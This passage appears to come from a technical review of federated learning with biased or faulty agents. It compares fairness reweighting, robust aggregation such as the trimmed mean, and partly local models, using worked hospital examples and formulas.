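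The agent that FairFed excluded on the Taiwanese data was the deliberately biased one. No experiment tested what happens to an honest agent that alone represents a minority, so the harm from exclusion is plausible but unmeasured. Unlike the original, the version of FairFed in these tests measured each agent's own trained model instead of the shared one, and it replaced the true overall gap with an average of the local gaps.

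When the biased agent in the US income data was less extreme, Fairis gave it slightly more than a third of the weight. The other agents had large gaps too, so the biased agent's gap was below average. Fairis had no general advantage when all agents were honest. With ten agents, FairFed had the smallest gap on the Taiwanese and US data, and Fairis had a larger gap than federated averaging on both. On the German data, Fairis did exactly as well as equal weighting, so its advantage over federated averaging there came from ignoring the agents' sizes.

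Other methods do the opposite and give more weight to whoever the model serves badly, as FedDIA does for robots in difficult arenas. *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Devices* (Selialia, Chandio and Anwar, 2024) applies this to agents with poor cameras. In its preliminary test with five agents, the shared model recognised 72% of images of the hardest class of object when all agents had clean images. When two agents had noisy images, this fell to 48% at those agents and 61% at the others. To improve results for the worst-served group, the method repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by a factor that depends on the group's error. The printed factor is $e^{-\eta\epsilon}$ for an error of $\epsilon$, which would reduce the worst-served group's weight, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

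This approach would help the tenth hospital, but it would also give more weight to a hospital with a faulty analyser. Again, telling the two hospitals apart requires outside evidence. BAMA's common test set provides some of that evidence, but only for the stereotypes in its two tests.

### What robust aggregation can and can't remove

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as the median or the trimmed mean, whose result a few faulty agents can't change much. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging, much as the server did in federated Q-learning with faulty agents.

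Suppose ten agents report one parameter. Eight report 0, the hospital with minority patients correctly reports 1, and a faulty agent reports 10. The plain average is 1.1, but without the faulty agent it would be 0.11. Dropping the highest and lowest values gives 0.125, which is close to the average without the faulty agent. Dropping the two highest and two lowest gives 0, because this also removes the hospital's report. If the faulty agent had reported −10 instead, dropping only the highest and lowest values would have removed the hospital's report.

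A formal definition shows why this problem is hard to avoid. Allouah, El Mrini and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Personalization in Federated Learning to Mitigate Adversarial Clients*, call a rule $R$ robust against $f$ faulty agents out of $n$ if, for any set $\mathcal{C}$ of $n-f$ agents with average $\bar v$,

$$\| R(v_1, \dots, v_n) - \bar v \|^2 \le \frac{\kappa}{n-f} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{C}} \| v_i - \bar v \|^2.$$

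The set has to be arbitrary because the server doesn't know which agents are sound. If the sound agents agree, the right side is zero and the rule recovers their average exactly. If they differ, the permitted error grows with their differences, and $\kappa$ is at best on the order of $f/n$. Giving each agent more data does not remove this error if the agents' populations really differ.

Robust rules also screen for unusual parameters, which a biased update may not have. Deliberate attacks on fairness can leave a model's accuracy intact, so robust rules and accuracy checks may both miss them.

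### Keeping part of the model local

If the agents don't all have to use exactly the same model, each can limit its exposure by mixing the robust average with its own estimate. For agents that estimate averages, Allouah and colleagues use

$$\hat\mu_i = (1-\alpha)\,\bar y_i + \alpha\, R(\bar y_1, \dots, \bar y_n),$$

where $\bar y_i$ is agent $i$'s own sample mean. They derive the weight that minimises an upper limit on the error. Let $A$ be the threshold from the ten hospitals, $\frac{s^2}{m}\left(1 - \frac{1}{n-f}\right)$ with $m$ patients per hospital, $b$ the agent's distance from the sound agents' average, and $V$ the variance of the sound agents' true means. Then

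$$\alpha^* = \frac{A}{(1+\kappa)A + b^2 + \kappa V}.$$

With no faulty agents, $\kappa$ can be zero, and the best mix is the same as in the hospital example. If two faulty hospitals join the ten sound ones, with 20 patients each, $s^2 = 100$ and $V = 4$, the formula used in the simulations, $\kappa = f/(n-2f)$, gives 0.25. For a hospital with $b = 1$, the best weight on the shared estimate then falls from 0.82 to 0.59. Even if all sound hospitals had the same true mean, the best weight would be only 0.8, because the robust average is noisier than the true average of the sound hospitals.

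In a simulation with 600 agents, 150 of them faulty, the best mix of local and shared learning halved the error compared with working alone. Allouah and colleagues also trained 20 agents to classify handwritten digits. When three or six agents were faulty and data were scarce, a partly local model was more accurate than either a local or a fully shared one. With nine faulty agents, the fully shared model classified fewer than half the digits correctly, despite robust aggregation. When agents had enough data and an easy task, local training was often better than any mix.

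A partly local model also protects the hospital with minority patients to some extent, because the hospital keeps what it learned from them even if the server drops its update. Minority patients who later go to one of the other nine hospitals don't benefit, because those hospitals have no minority patient records to learn from.
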